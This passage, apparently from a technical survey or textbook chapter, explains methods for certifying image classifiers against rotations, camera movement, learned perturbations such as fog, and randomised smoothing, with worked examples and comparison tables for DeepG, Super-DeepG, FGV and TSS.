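The line touches the first and last samples and stays below the others, but it isn't a valid bound because its height at φ = 0 is 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1. With ε = 0.02, DeepG finds M = 0.08, so the final line is 0.97 − 0.9φ.

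The second step requires a Lipschitz constant L for h. On a piece of width w, no point is further than w/2 from the centre, so

h(κ) ≤ h(centre) + L·w/2.

With several parameters, the right-hand side has one such term for each. Suppose L is 2 per radian in the example. Near the centre of the range, at φ = 0.4, h is 0.71 − 0.92 = −0.21, so h cannot exceed about −0.21 + 0.785 = 0.575 anywhere. This is far above the true maximum, so DeepG splits the range, computes a new bound for each part, and keeps splitting the part with the highest bound. It can soon ignore the middle of the range, because between 0.3 and 0.5, h is at most −0.21 + 0.2 = −0.01, which is less than its value of 0 at φ = 0.1. The search therefore concentrates on the places where the line might be too high.

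### How fast can a pixel change?

The Lipschitz constant L follows from the chain rule. When the image rotates, the point that supplies an output pixel at distance r from the centre moves r pixel widths per radian. Moving that point one pixel width along a row or column changes the interpolated value by at most the largest difference between neighbouring pixels along the way. L is therefore largest near the edge of a high-contrast image. DeepG computes these limits by interval arithmetic on the derivative and repeats the calculation for every part, so L often falls as the parts shrink.

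The derivative does not exist everywhere. Bilinear interpolation is continuous, but its slope can change abruptly when the point crosses into the next square of four pixels. For example, if a row contains the values 0, 1, 0, the interpolated value rises by 1 per pixel width to a sharp peak, then falls at the same rate.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, prove that a Lipschitz constant can be obtained despite such kinks by bounding the derivative wherever it exists. The change in h between two parameter values is the integral of its slope, and isolated kinks do not affect an integral. Their program computes the range of slopes separately for each square the point may visit and uses the most extreme values.

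DeepG's second step requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with a jump doesn't have. Constructing the lines this way therefore requires a continuous function, although the verifier that later uses them doesn't.

The tolerance ε also matters for soundness. The search procedure published by Batten and colleagues returns the largest violation found at a sample point, without adding ε as DeepG does. A line shifted by only that amount could still be too high by up to ε, which is 0.01 in their experiments.

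### What the lines gain

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with intervals and with a stronger baseline, linear bounds for each separate addition and multiplication in the transformation. The table shows the share of images that each method certified:

| Transformation | Intervals | Lines for each operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
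| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

The middle column shows that linear bounds help even when computed one operation at a time, but bounding the whole transformation as a single function helps much more.

For rotations of up to 30° in either direction on MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images that the network classified correctly, and intervals certified 7.1%. When rotation by 5°, scaling by 5%, a contrast change of 5% and a small brightness change could all occur at once, DeepG's share fell to 34%, and intervals certified none.

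DeepG needs few samples but a fairly small tolerance, ε. In a test that combined rotation by up to 2° with scaling by up to 5%, the verifier certified 54.8% of images with 100 samples and ε = 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.01 raised this to 96.5% and increased the time needed to compute the lines from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and ε = 0.00001, the verifier certified 98.2% of images, but computing the lines took 46 seconds. A tolerance of 0.1 can move every pixel's lines by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, which affects the verifier much as adding pixel noise would.

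The lines also helped on a residual network with 312,000 neurons, where DeepG certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2° and intervals certified 1.3%. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds, and verifying the network then took 528 seconds per image.

Balunović and colleagues prove that their lines are asymptotically optimal, meaning that with enough samples, the average gap is within ε of the smallest possible gap with high probability. This guarantee applies to each pixel separately, and as with activation functions, the closest line for one pixel may not give the best bound on the network's output.

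### Several lines per pixel

A single pair of lines bounds a strongly curved pixel function loosely. In the example above, the upper line that best fits the five samples is 1.02 − 0.25φ. At φ = 0.7, this line gives an upper bound of 0.845, but the pixel's value is 0.44.

Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side, and the pixel value must lie below all the upper lines and above all the lower ones. They first fit a single pair of lines, find the sample where the curve is furthest from the line on the opposite side, and divide the samples there. They then fit one line to each group, but require both lines to be valid at every sample. In the example, the samples for the upper bound are divided at φ = 0.4, and the second line is 1.665 − 1.75φ. At φ = 0.7, this line lowers the upper bound from 0.845 to 0.44, before the usual shift.

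A second lower line would not tighten the lower bound here, because the samples bend downwards and the chord from the first to the last is already the lower edge of their convex hull. Even with unlimited lines, the bounds can only approach the convex hull of the curve. Batten and colleagues found that two lines help most when the curve has one sharp peak or valley.

Linear bound propagation keeps only one line per side, so Batten and colleagues pass their constraints to VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. On a small convolutional network from the 2020 competition, without splitting the parameter range and with a limit of 30 minutes per query, VENUS proved robustness for the following shares of 50 MNIST images:

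| Transformation | One line per side | Two lines per side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

The largest gains were 32 percentage points, for shearing and translation. This seems to be what Batten and colleagues mean when they report resolving up to 32% more cases. The average time also fell in all four tests, because a tighter description of the images made the problems easier to solve.

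The results for a two-layer network also show that a counterexample in this setting may not be real. For shearing, with one line per side, the solver proved 20% of the queries and found counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines, it proved 26%. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three of them had a counterexample with one line and a proof with two. The proofs cover every sheared image, so those counterexamples must have satisfied the linear constraints even though no shear could produce them.

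### Closed formulas and narrower pieces

DeepG solves a linear program for every pixel and then searches step by step for the largest violation. Neither step suits a GPU, which works best performing the same calculation on many numbers at once. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, replaces both steps with formulas.

For the first step, they use the fact that the best lower line touches at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up. Suppose it passes through sample p, with angle θₚ and pixel value Gₚ. To stay below the samples on the right, its slope A can be at most the smallest slope from p to any of them. To stay below those on the left, A has to be at least the largest slope from any of them to p:

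max over k to the left of (Gₚ − Gₖ)/(θₚ − θₖ) ≤ A ≤ min over k to the right of (Gₖ − Gₚ)/(θₖ − θₚ).

If θₚ is below the average sample angle, the largest permitted slope gives the smallest average gap. If it is above the average, the smallest slope does. (Cohen and colleagues print these two cases the wrong way round. For the first sample, the printed rule would take the slope from samples further to the left, and there are none.)

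In the example, the slopes from the first sample to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The smallest is −0.9, which gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, the same line the linear program finds. No lower bounding line can pass through the sample at 0.4, because its slope would have to be both at least −0.2 and at most −1.6. Super-DeepG computes one candidate line per sample for all pixels at once and keeps the best one.

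For the correction, it divides the piece into N equal parts instead of deciding where to split next. It evaluates the gap between line and curve at each centre and allows for a further error of L·w/(2N). This error is at most ε if

N ≥ L·w/(2ε).

With L = 2, w = 0.785 and ε = 0.02, the example needs 40 parts. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues measured Lipschitz constants of up to 29 per radian, so a 1° piece with ε = 0.001 needs about 250 parts. A uniform grid wastes evaluations where DeepG would skip them, but a GPU can do them all at once.

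Super-DeepG runs inside auto_LiRPA as a custom operation placed in front of the network, and CROWN or a related method then bounds the output. Its developers compared it with DeepG on 100 images per network:

| Transformation | Width of each piece | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by up to 30° | 6° | 86% | 86% | 48.38 s | 0.13 s |
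| MNIST, rotation by up to 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 10° | 1° | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling by up to 1% | 1% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing by up to 2% | 2% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 s | 0.18 s |

The MNIST network classified 98 of the 100 images correctly, so with 1° pieces both tools certified every image they could have.

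Part of the time difference comes from the hardware. Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on a GPU and DeepG on an older processor inside a software container, and note that DeepG was slower there than in its original paper. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), DeepG took only 78 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 rotation, at the same certified rate of 65%. That is still 41 times as long as Super-DeepG's 1.90 seconds, but the table shows a factor of more than 1,200.

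A comparison with the method of Batten and colleagues shows when extra lines are worthwhile. For the MNIST rotation with 6° pieces, two lines per side certified 91% of the images in 28.3 seconds each, while Super-DeepG certified 86% in 1.14 seconds with the same number of samples and parts. However, the two methods also used different verifiers. In their own tests, Batten and colleagues certified 89 of the 98 correctly classified images with VENUS and one line, and 91 with two. DeepG had certified 86 with the looser DeepPoly. The better verifier therefore accounts for about three of the five extra images and the second line for two. (They describe the pieces as 3° wide, but ten of those would cover only half of the 60° range.)

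With 1° pieces, one line per side was enough to certify all 98 images in 0.40 seconds. The pixel functions are nearly straight on such a narrow piece, so a second line would barely tighten the bounds. Narrow pieces also allowed Cohen and colleagues to reduce the samples from 1,000 to 10 and the parts from 14,500 to 250.

This depends on having a single parameter. With d parameters, the uniform grid has N^d parts, so two parameters at 250 parts each require 62,500 evaluations per pixel. The fitted line becomes a plane through d + 1 samples, and Super-DeepG tries every group of that size. This remains manageable with two parameters, since ten samples contain only 120 groups of three. The number of pieces also multiplies, so tighter constraints on each piece may become worth the extra computation again.

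### Fast intervals and networks trained for them

Yang and colleagues instead kept intervals, the loosest kind of bound, in their verifier FGV and made them fast enough to compute during training.

FGV's speed-up comes from reusing computations across images. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the size of the image, but not on its content, so FGV computes an interval for each weight once and uses it for every image in a batch. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the others.

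The training method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), chooses a random parameter value θ for each batch and puts a narrow interval of width 2ν around it. It then minimises

λ·(ordinary loss at θ) + (1 − λ)·(loss for the worst-case scores over [θ − ν, θ + ν]).

The worst-case scores combine FGV's lower bound for the correct class with its upper bounds for every other class. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and certified robustness. Because θ changes from batch to batch, the network gradually becomes robust across the full range.

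The next table compares results for CGT and FGV on 10,000 images with results for DeepG on 100 images. DeepG's networks were trained on randomly transformed images and on pixel noise chosen to fool them.

| Transformation | Certified, CGT with FGV | Certified, DeepG | Accuracy, CGT | Accuracy, DeepG's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by up to 30° | 94.2% | 86% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, translation by up to 2 pixels each way | 89.8% | 77% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
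| MNIST, the combination of four changes above | 92.6% | 34% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 10° | 63.2% | 65% | 80.5% | 71.2% |

FGV took 0.00045 seconds per image on the MNIST rotation. Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network to be certifiable and checking it with a fast, imprecise verifier works better than applying precise bounds to a network without such training.

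Super-DeepG weakens that conclusion for transformations with one parameter. It certified 98% for the MNIST rotation on DeepG's original network, more than CGT achieved. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, it certified 65%, compared with 23% for FGV. Both methods were also tested on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs with 200 classes. For shearing by up to 2%, Super-DeepG certified 48% of 100 images on a competition network with 59% accuracy and no geometric training. FGV certified 18.7% on a CGT network with 27.3% accuracy. For rotation by up to 5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% and FGV 13.1%. However, these networks differ in more than their training for rotation or shearing, and there are no comparable Super-DeepG results for the MNIST combination in which CGT's advantage was largest.

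### Cameras that turn and move

Rotation, scaling, shearing and translation don't change an image's perspective, but turning the camera to one side does. For example, one half of a traffic sign may grow while the other shrinks. Durand and colleagues extended the method to these changes, called homographies, which map one image to another while keeping straight lines straight.

If the camera only turns sideways (yaw), the formula is short. Let F be the focal length in pixels, x_c the column at the centre of the image, and ρ the angle between the camera's axis and the ray that reaches column u, so tan ρ = (u − x_c)/F. After a turn by ψ, the pixel's value comes from column

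u₀ = x_c + F·tan(ψ + ρ)

of the original image. (Durand and colleagues write the same function with sines and cosines.) The tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches 90°, so the formula breaks at a critical turn of 90° − ρ. At that angle, the ray runs parallel to the original image plane and never meets it. For larger turns, the formula gives a column on the opposite side of the image, although the ray now points to something that was behind the camera.

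The Lipschitz constant becomes a problem before the turn reaches the critical angle, because the source point moves along the row at F/cos²(ψ + ρ) per radian, which is 1.3F when ψ + ρ is 30° and 33F when it is 80°. The verifier therefore has to keep the range of turns below the critical angle of every pixel. This is easy in practice. A camera with a 60° field of view has ρ = 30° at the edge, so its critical turn is 60°. A 10° turn could reach the critical angle only if the field of view were at least 160°.

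The break in the formula is therefore unlikely to explain why Durand and colleagues could not certify any MNIST image for rotations of up to 10°.

A camera that moves as well as turns sees near objects shift more than distant ones, so the new image depends on the shape of the scene. Durand and colleagues assume that the scene is a plane, such as a traffic sign or a runway, and use the matrix

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

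K describes the camera, R its rotation and t its change in position. The vector n is perpendicular to the plane, and d is the distance to the plane. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the yaw formula is valid for any scene. For other movements, the certificate covers only flat objects with nothing in front of them, photographed by a camera whose lens distortion is known.

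Durand and colleagues bound the resulting pixel functions with several lines per side, as Batten and colleagues do. They report a speed-up of up to 89% over the earlier implementation and bounds up to 7% tighter. They also applied the method to a network that classifies whether a runway is visible, and found that camera movements could expose weaknesses in the network.

### From one image to a control loop

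A network that steers a vehicle outputs a number instead of a class, so the verifier bounds the range of that number. Yang and colleagues did this for a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road, when the picture may rotate by up to 2° either way:

| Training | Average error | Certified worst-case average error | Average width of the certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
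| With dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. The network trained with it had the smallest ordinary error, but its certified range was still almost as wide as the full range of possible steering angles. Only the CGT network received a useful guarantee.

Such a guarantee applies to one photograph. In a moving vehicle, the image depends on the vehicle's position, and the steering command computed from that image changes the next position. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* uses geometric transformations to bound the images that a range of positions can produce, then bounds the positions to which the controller can steer the vehicle from that range.

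A small example shows why these bounds should keep the dependence on position. Suppose a vehicle's offset x from its lane's centre is between −0.1 m and 0.1 m, and the controller moves it by between −0.6x − 0.02 and −0.6x + 0.02. The new offset is then 0.4x plus or minus 0.02, so the bound on the vehicle's distance from the centre shrinks from 0.1 m to 0.06 m. If the verifier stores only an interval for the movement, that interval is −0.08 m to 0.08 m, and the bound on the distance grows to 0.18 m. It keeps growing at every step, although the vehicle is safe.

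### Interpolation that jumps

Some software copies the nearest original pixel instead of averaging four. As the angle changes, the value of an output pixel then stays constant over a range of angles and jumps to another value. A function with such jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so DeepG's correction step does not apply.

Linear bounds still exist, and for rotation they are easy to find. An output pixel changes its source when the source point crosses the midline between two rows or columns, and a formula gives the angles at which this happens. The pixel's value is constant between these angles, so a line fitted to both ends of every step needs no correction.

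If the transformation has a single parameter, the verifier doesn't need bounding lines. Only finitely many different images can occur, so it can run the network on all of them, much as it can for a brightness shift in a binarised network. When a 28 × 28 image is rotated by up to 30° either way, the output pixels change their source pixels about 11,000 times in total, so an exact answer takes at most about 23,000 runs.

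Balunović and colleagues point out that the transformed images can be enumerated in the discrete setting of *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (the VeriVis paper), but not in their own setting, where the images form an uncountable set. Because bilinear interpolation is continuous, it produces a slightly different image for almost every angle. DeepG therefore has to bound the images instead of enumerating them, and the same continuity makes those bounds possible.

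## What can be certified when there is no formula, or no usable linear bound?

No known formula turns a photograph of a street into the same street in snow, whereas a rotation has an exact one. One solution is to train a second network to produce the perturbed images and place it in front of the classifier, like an SP-layer learned from data. Another is randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier with one that averages over many random perturbations. Smoothing still needs a program that applies the perturbation, but it needs no linear bounds on the classifier, so it also works for networks too large for the verifiers described so far.

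### Learning the perturbation from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, such as the same scene under two different lights. From these they train a generator g(z, x), a network that takes the original image x and a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and outputs a perturbed image. The learned perturbation set is

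S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

S(x) has the same form as the attack set in Semantify-NN, with the latent code in place of a hue shift. But nobody has chosen what the numbers in the code mean, and the definition alone does not guarantee that S(x) contains realistic images. Wong and Kolter therefore set two conditions. The necessary subset condition requires that for a real perturbed image, S(x) contains an image within a small distance δ of it. The sufficient likelihood condition requires that random codes from the ball produce real perturbations with high probability. Certificates depend mainly on the first condition, because a certificate for a set that misses the real images does not apply to them. The second is more useful for generating extra training images.

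The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) with three networks. The encoder receives the original and perturbed images and outputs a normal distribution over codes. The decoder, g, reconstructs the perturbed image from the original and a code. The prior network predicts the distribution over codes from the original alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error and the difference between the two distributions. The ball is centred on the prior's mean, and its radius is measured in the prior's standard deviations.

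Wong and Kolter prove that a sufficiently well-trained CVAE meets both conditions. The proof for the first condition uses an averaging argument. Suppose the average squared error over all codes is 0.01, and take a ball that holds half of the probability. At least one code in the ball must have a squared error of 0.02 or less, since otherwise the ball alone would contribute more than 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the average. The full theorem uses a larger ball to allow for the remaining difference between the encoder's and the prior's distributions.

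However, the theorem guarantees only that some generated image is close to the real one. For 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10, including fog and blur, the average error on test images was 0.005. If this is a mean squared difference between pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest generated image typically differs from the real one by 0.07 per pixel value, or 18 of 255 brightness levels. Typical verification benchmarks use L_∞ noise of only 1 to 8 levels. A certificate for the generated images therefore doesn't automatically extend to the real ones, even if they look alike.

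The radius of the ball involves a similar compromise. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encodings, so even the largest ball leaves out a quarter of them. A much larger ball would include codes that were rare in the generator's training. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) warns that extreme codes can produce garbage, and proposes a weaker guarantee that the property holds with high probability over randomly drawn codes.

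### Lines through latent space

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) reduce the latent space to a single line. An encoder turns a photograph of a face and its mirror image into two codes, and decoding the points on the line between them gives pictures of the head turning from one side to the other. They aim to prove that a network that detects attributes such as baldness gives the same answer for all these pictures.

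The pictures lie along a curve, so convex methods have to include the average of the two end images, as they do for rotation. On a handwritten-digit version of the problem, two such methods proved nothing. An exact method instead follows the line through the network. A ReLU network is affine between the points where one of its ReLUs switches, so the line becomes a chain of straight segments. There can be too many segments to store, and the exact method often ran out of memory on faces. ApproxLine, the method of Mirman and colleagues, replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes and propagates the boxes as intervals.

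In the paper's example, the chain runs through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and the last segment represents 40% of the codes on the line. A ReLU layer replaces negative coordinates with zero, which turns the four segments into six. The first five fit in a box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5), so ApproxLine stores only this box, with a weight of 0.6, and the last segment. The whole box passes the final check, but part of the last segment fails. This proves that at least 60% of the codes give the right answer, whereas random sampling would give only an estimate.

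ApproxLine determined the average share of correct answers to within 0.002 in less than 30 seconds, for a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a detector with 24,676. It proved that 32 of 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole of a line that turned one head, and 30 along a line that added a moustache to a face. The answer for "no beard" was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the moustache line.

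*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses only interval bounds, computed over small ranges of chosen latent dimensions such as the angle of a face.

### Leaving the generator out of the proof

Putting a generator in front of the classifier makes verification harder because the bounds have to pass through both networks. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, also point out that a poor decoder can make a classifier look robust. If the decoder cannot generate glasses, for example, the verification result may wrongly suggest that glasses never affect the prediction.

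The method moves the latent space inside the classifier. It splits the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into features, and later layers, which turn the features into a prediction. After the early layers it attaches an encoding head, a small invertible network that maps features to latent codes. If the head computes Wx + b with an invertible matrix W, its inverse is W⁻¹(y − b), which is another ordinary layer. The verifier starts from a set of codes and computes bounds through only the inverse of the head and the later layers. The decoder is still needed for training and for displaying counterexamples, but the proof doesn't use it.

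Hanspal and Lomuscio tested both approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from 64 × 64 photographs of faces. Each of the 100 queries covered the line between the codes of a face and its mirror image. The FID score measures how much generated images differ from real ones, and lower is better:

| Method | FID | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder in front | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
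| Deeper decoder in front | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder in front | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding head, 32 dimensions | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Encoding head, 392 dimensions | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

When a decoder is placed in front of the network, proofs get harder as the decoder gets more realistic, and nothing could be proved with the most realistic one. The problem would probably be worse for diffusion models, because they run a large network many times to make one image and the bounds would have to pass through every run.

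The encoding head does not solve this problem, because its proofs cover a different set. The heads in the table have a single layer, so their inverse turns a line of codes into a nearly straight line of features. The verifier therefore checks features between those of the two photographs, whether or not any image has them. Hanspal and Lomuscio tested how close real images come to this line by using images of objects in intermediate poses. For most queries, the codes of these images were closer to the line than in an untrained latent space, but they were not exactly on it. The certificate may therefore not cover a photograph of a half-turned head.

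Counterexamples have the same weakness. On the face data, only 34% of them still fooled the classifier after decoding. However, a gradient search starting from them found a valid counterexample in every case, in a median of 2.75 steps instead of 174.

The method also depends on the set being narrow. When all 32 latent dimensions could vary at once, Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify a range of at most ±0.01, and did so for fewer than 10% of queries.

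### Sigmoids in the generator

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, keep the generator in the proof and deal with a problem in its last layer. Image generators usually end with a sigmoid or tanh for each pixel value, which means 784 sigmoids for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid doesn't become linear after any finite number of cuts. The earlier verifiers they compare with bounded each sigmoid once and could make no progress if the proof failed. (GenBaB, which splits such functions, came later.)

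Their method starts by bounding each sigmoid between two lines and passes the problem to Marabou. If Marabou returns a supposed counterexample, the method finds the sigmoids whose output in that counterexample differs from the true sigmoid of their input, and tightens the bounds at those points. For example, on the range [−1, 3.5], the lower line from the earlier section is 0.156z + 0.425. Marabou might return z = 1 with an output of 0.581, although the sigmoid of 1 is 0.731. A lower bound made of two straight pieces that meet at (1, 0.731) excludes this point. Slopes of 0.236 on the left and 0.095 on the right keep the new bound below the curve.

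The two pieces form a corner that points upwards, so Marabou has to treat z ≤ 1 and z > 1 as separate cases. Refining thousands of sigmoids at once would create too many cases. The method therefore refines at most 30 in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

For fog on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius in latent space was 0.219 with linear bounds alone, 0.273 when Marabou also split the ReLUs, and 0.287 when refinement was added. Refinement increased the average time from 33.5 to 140.8 seconds. Across ten combinations of generator and classifier, splitting the ReLUs raised the radius by 25% to 41%, and refinement added another 5% to 13%.

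The next table shows how many of 100 images Wu and colleagues certified at three radii:

| Learned perturbation | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shearing | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii, measured in standard deviations of the code, are small. Half a standard deviation either way includes 38% of a normal distribution in one dimension, but only 0.05% in eight. The rows are also hard to compare, because the same radius can mean a large change for one generator and a small one for another. For rotation and shearing, which have formulas, the geometric methods of the previous section give a guarantee in degrees or per cent and are clearly preferable.

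Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. If a generator always returned the original image whatever the code, every classifier that labels the original correctly would be certified against any amount of snow. Checking Wong and Kolter's first condition on held-out pairs would reveal this, but no such test can detect kinds of snow that are missing from the data. The fog in this experiment came from an image-processing program, so the generator learned to imitate simulated fog.

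When a proof fails, the developer can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but a successful proof provides no image to inspect.

### A classifier that averages over random changes

*TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2021) certifies transformations without computing bounds inside any network. It builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary trained network, the base classifier h. The smoothed classifier transforms the image many times by random amounts, runs h on each result, and returns the class with the highest average probability.

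Suppose the random change is a brightness shift, uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and h outputs "stop sign" for 90% of these shifts. If the photograph is brightened by 0.2 before it reaches the classifier, the total shift lies between −0.3 and 0.7, which overlaps 80% of the original range. The probability of "stop sign" can therefore fall by at most 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.7, and no other class can rise above 0.3. By the same reasoning, "stop sign" remains the most probable class for every brightness change smaller than 0.4.

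This argument depends only on how often h gives each answer, not on how it computes them, so h can be a binarised network, a network with unsupported operations, or a program that nobody can inspect. The argument still holds when h is discontinuous, because the averaged probabilities change gradually even where h switches abruptly.

Other noise distributions give different limits. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction is safe for changes smaller than

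(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, p_B is an upper bound on that of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point of the standard normal distribution. For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is 2.3. Blur can only increase, so Li and colleagues can use exponential noise for it, and the limit rises to 3.9 for the same standard deviation.

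The exact probabilities are unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 random samples per image and use a statistical lower bound for p_A. They allow a 0.1% chance that the estimate is wrong.

### Transformations that combine, and rotation

The stop-sign argument also requires that brightening by 0.2 and then by a random amount has the same effect as brightening once by the sum. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is equivalent to applying it once with another parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squared radii add up. Combinations of brightness and contrast changes are also resolvable, and so is translation by whole pixels if the image is reflected at its edges. Their formula for brightness does not include clipping. Clipping would break resolvability because a pixel of 0.95 raised by 0.1 would stop at 1, and lowering it by 0.1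 would then give 0.9 instead of 0.95.

A learned perturbation is not necessarily resolvable either. Wong and Kolter apply smoothing to latent codes, and any generator could be used because the method needs only sampled images. But a photograph taken in fog comes without the clear original or the latent code. If the classifier adds random fog to that photograph, the result may not be an image the generator could have made from the original.

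Rotation isn't resolvable because each rotation interpolates between pixels and blurs the picture slightly. Rotating an image twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°. Li and colleagues therefore use random pixel noise instead of random rotations and proceed as follows:

1. They rotate the image by N evenly spaced angles.
2. For each rotated image, they estimate the class probabilities under pixel noise. The formula above then gives an L_2 radius R within which the prediction cannot change.
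3. They compute an upper bound M on the L_2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N samples.
4. If M is smaller than every R, each rotated image lies in a ball where the prediction is certified.

The third step covers the angles between the samples. It measures distances at n more angles in each gap and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the distances can change between those angles. This step doesn't run a network, and it takes less than two seconds on a CIFAR-10 image with N = 556 and n = 200. The second step is much slower. With 10,000 noisy copies per angle, it could require 5.56 million runs of h for one image, although Li and colleagues stop sampling at an angle once they have proved a large enough radius.

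As in DeepG, the rotation must be continuous, although h need not be. To avoid sudden changes at the edges, Li and colleagues blacken everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes about 21% of a square image.

### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. They trained the base classifiers on randomly perturbed images. The table gives the share of images that were both correct and certified, and the accuracy of smoothed and ordinary networks under attack:

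| Transformation | Certified, smoothed | Under attack, smoothed | Under attack, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation by up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation by up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

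For brightness, contrast and blur, certified accuracy is far higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. For rotation and scaling, smoothing provides a proof but makes the network little or no more resistant to attack in practice. The ordinary network classifies 74.4% of unmodified images correctly, and it does better than the smoothed network under scaling attacks. Li and colleagues explain that their certification lowers accuracy on unmodified images, which also lowers accuracy under attack.

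Certifying one ImageNet photograph took about 200 to 2,000 seconds. Ordinary predictions are also slower, because the smoothed classifier runs h many times for each image. Deploying h alone would save time but lose the guarantee, which applies only to the smoothed classifier.

### Comparison with linear bounds

For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, TSS certified 70.6% of images and Super-DeepG 65%, though on different networks. For rotations of up to 30°, Li and colleagues report 63.6% for TSS and 10.6% for DeepG. They gave DeepG at most 1,000 seconds per image, so the faster Super-DeepG might narrow the difference.

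The advantage of smoothing is clearer on large images. Super-DeepG certified 18% of images on Tiny ImageNet for rotations of up to 5°, whereas TSS certified 30.4% on full-size ImageNet for rotations of up to 30°. Linear bounds also work on ImageNet for changes with a single colour parameter, as VeeP showed for lightness.

| | Linear bounds and a formula | Generator in front of the classifier | Smoothing |
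|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | certain | certain | 99.9% confidence in TSS |
| Certified classifier | the trained network | the trained network | a slower, averaged version |
| Images covered | all that the formula gives | all that the generator gives for the chosen codes | all that the transformation gives |
| Required of the network | bounds for every operation | bounds for every operation, including the generator's | only that it can be run |
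| Required of the perturbation | a formula | example pairs | a rule for combining changes, or a Lipschitz constant |

Durand and colleagues chose linear bounds for camera movement because statistical methods give a weaker guarantee, and because they wanted to avoid surrogate networks and complex simulations. The sampling scheme that TSS uses for rotation could also work for a moving camera if a program can render the scene from each sampled position and bound how much the image changes between samples. For flat scenes, the homography formula makes both possible. In other scenes, a single photograph does not show surfaces hidden behind nearer objects, so any of these methods would first need a model of the scene.

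## When is a certificate correct on paper and wrong for the running system?

A certificate applies to the function the verifier analysed, usually a formula for the perturbed images followed by a network that computes with real numbers. The running system may store images in 8 bits, fill in missing pixels by a different rule, or round after every addition. If any of these differences can change the prediction, the certificate doesn't cover the running system, even if every step of the proof is correct.

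### Images stored in whole levels

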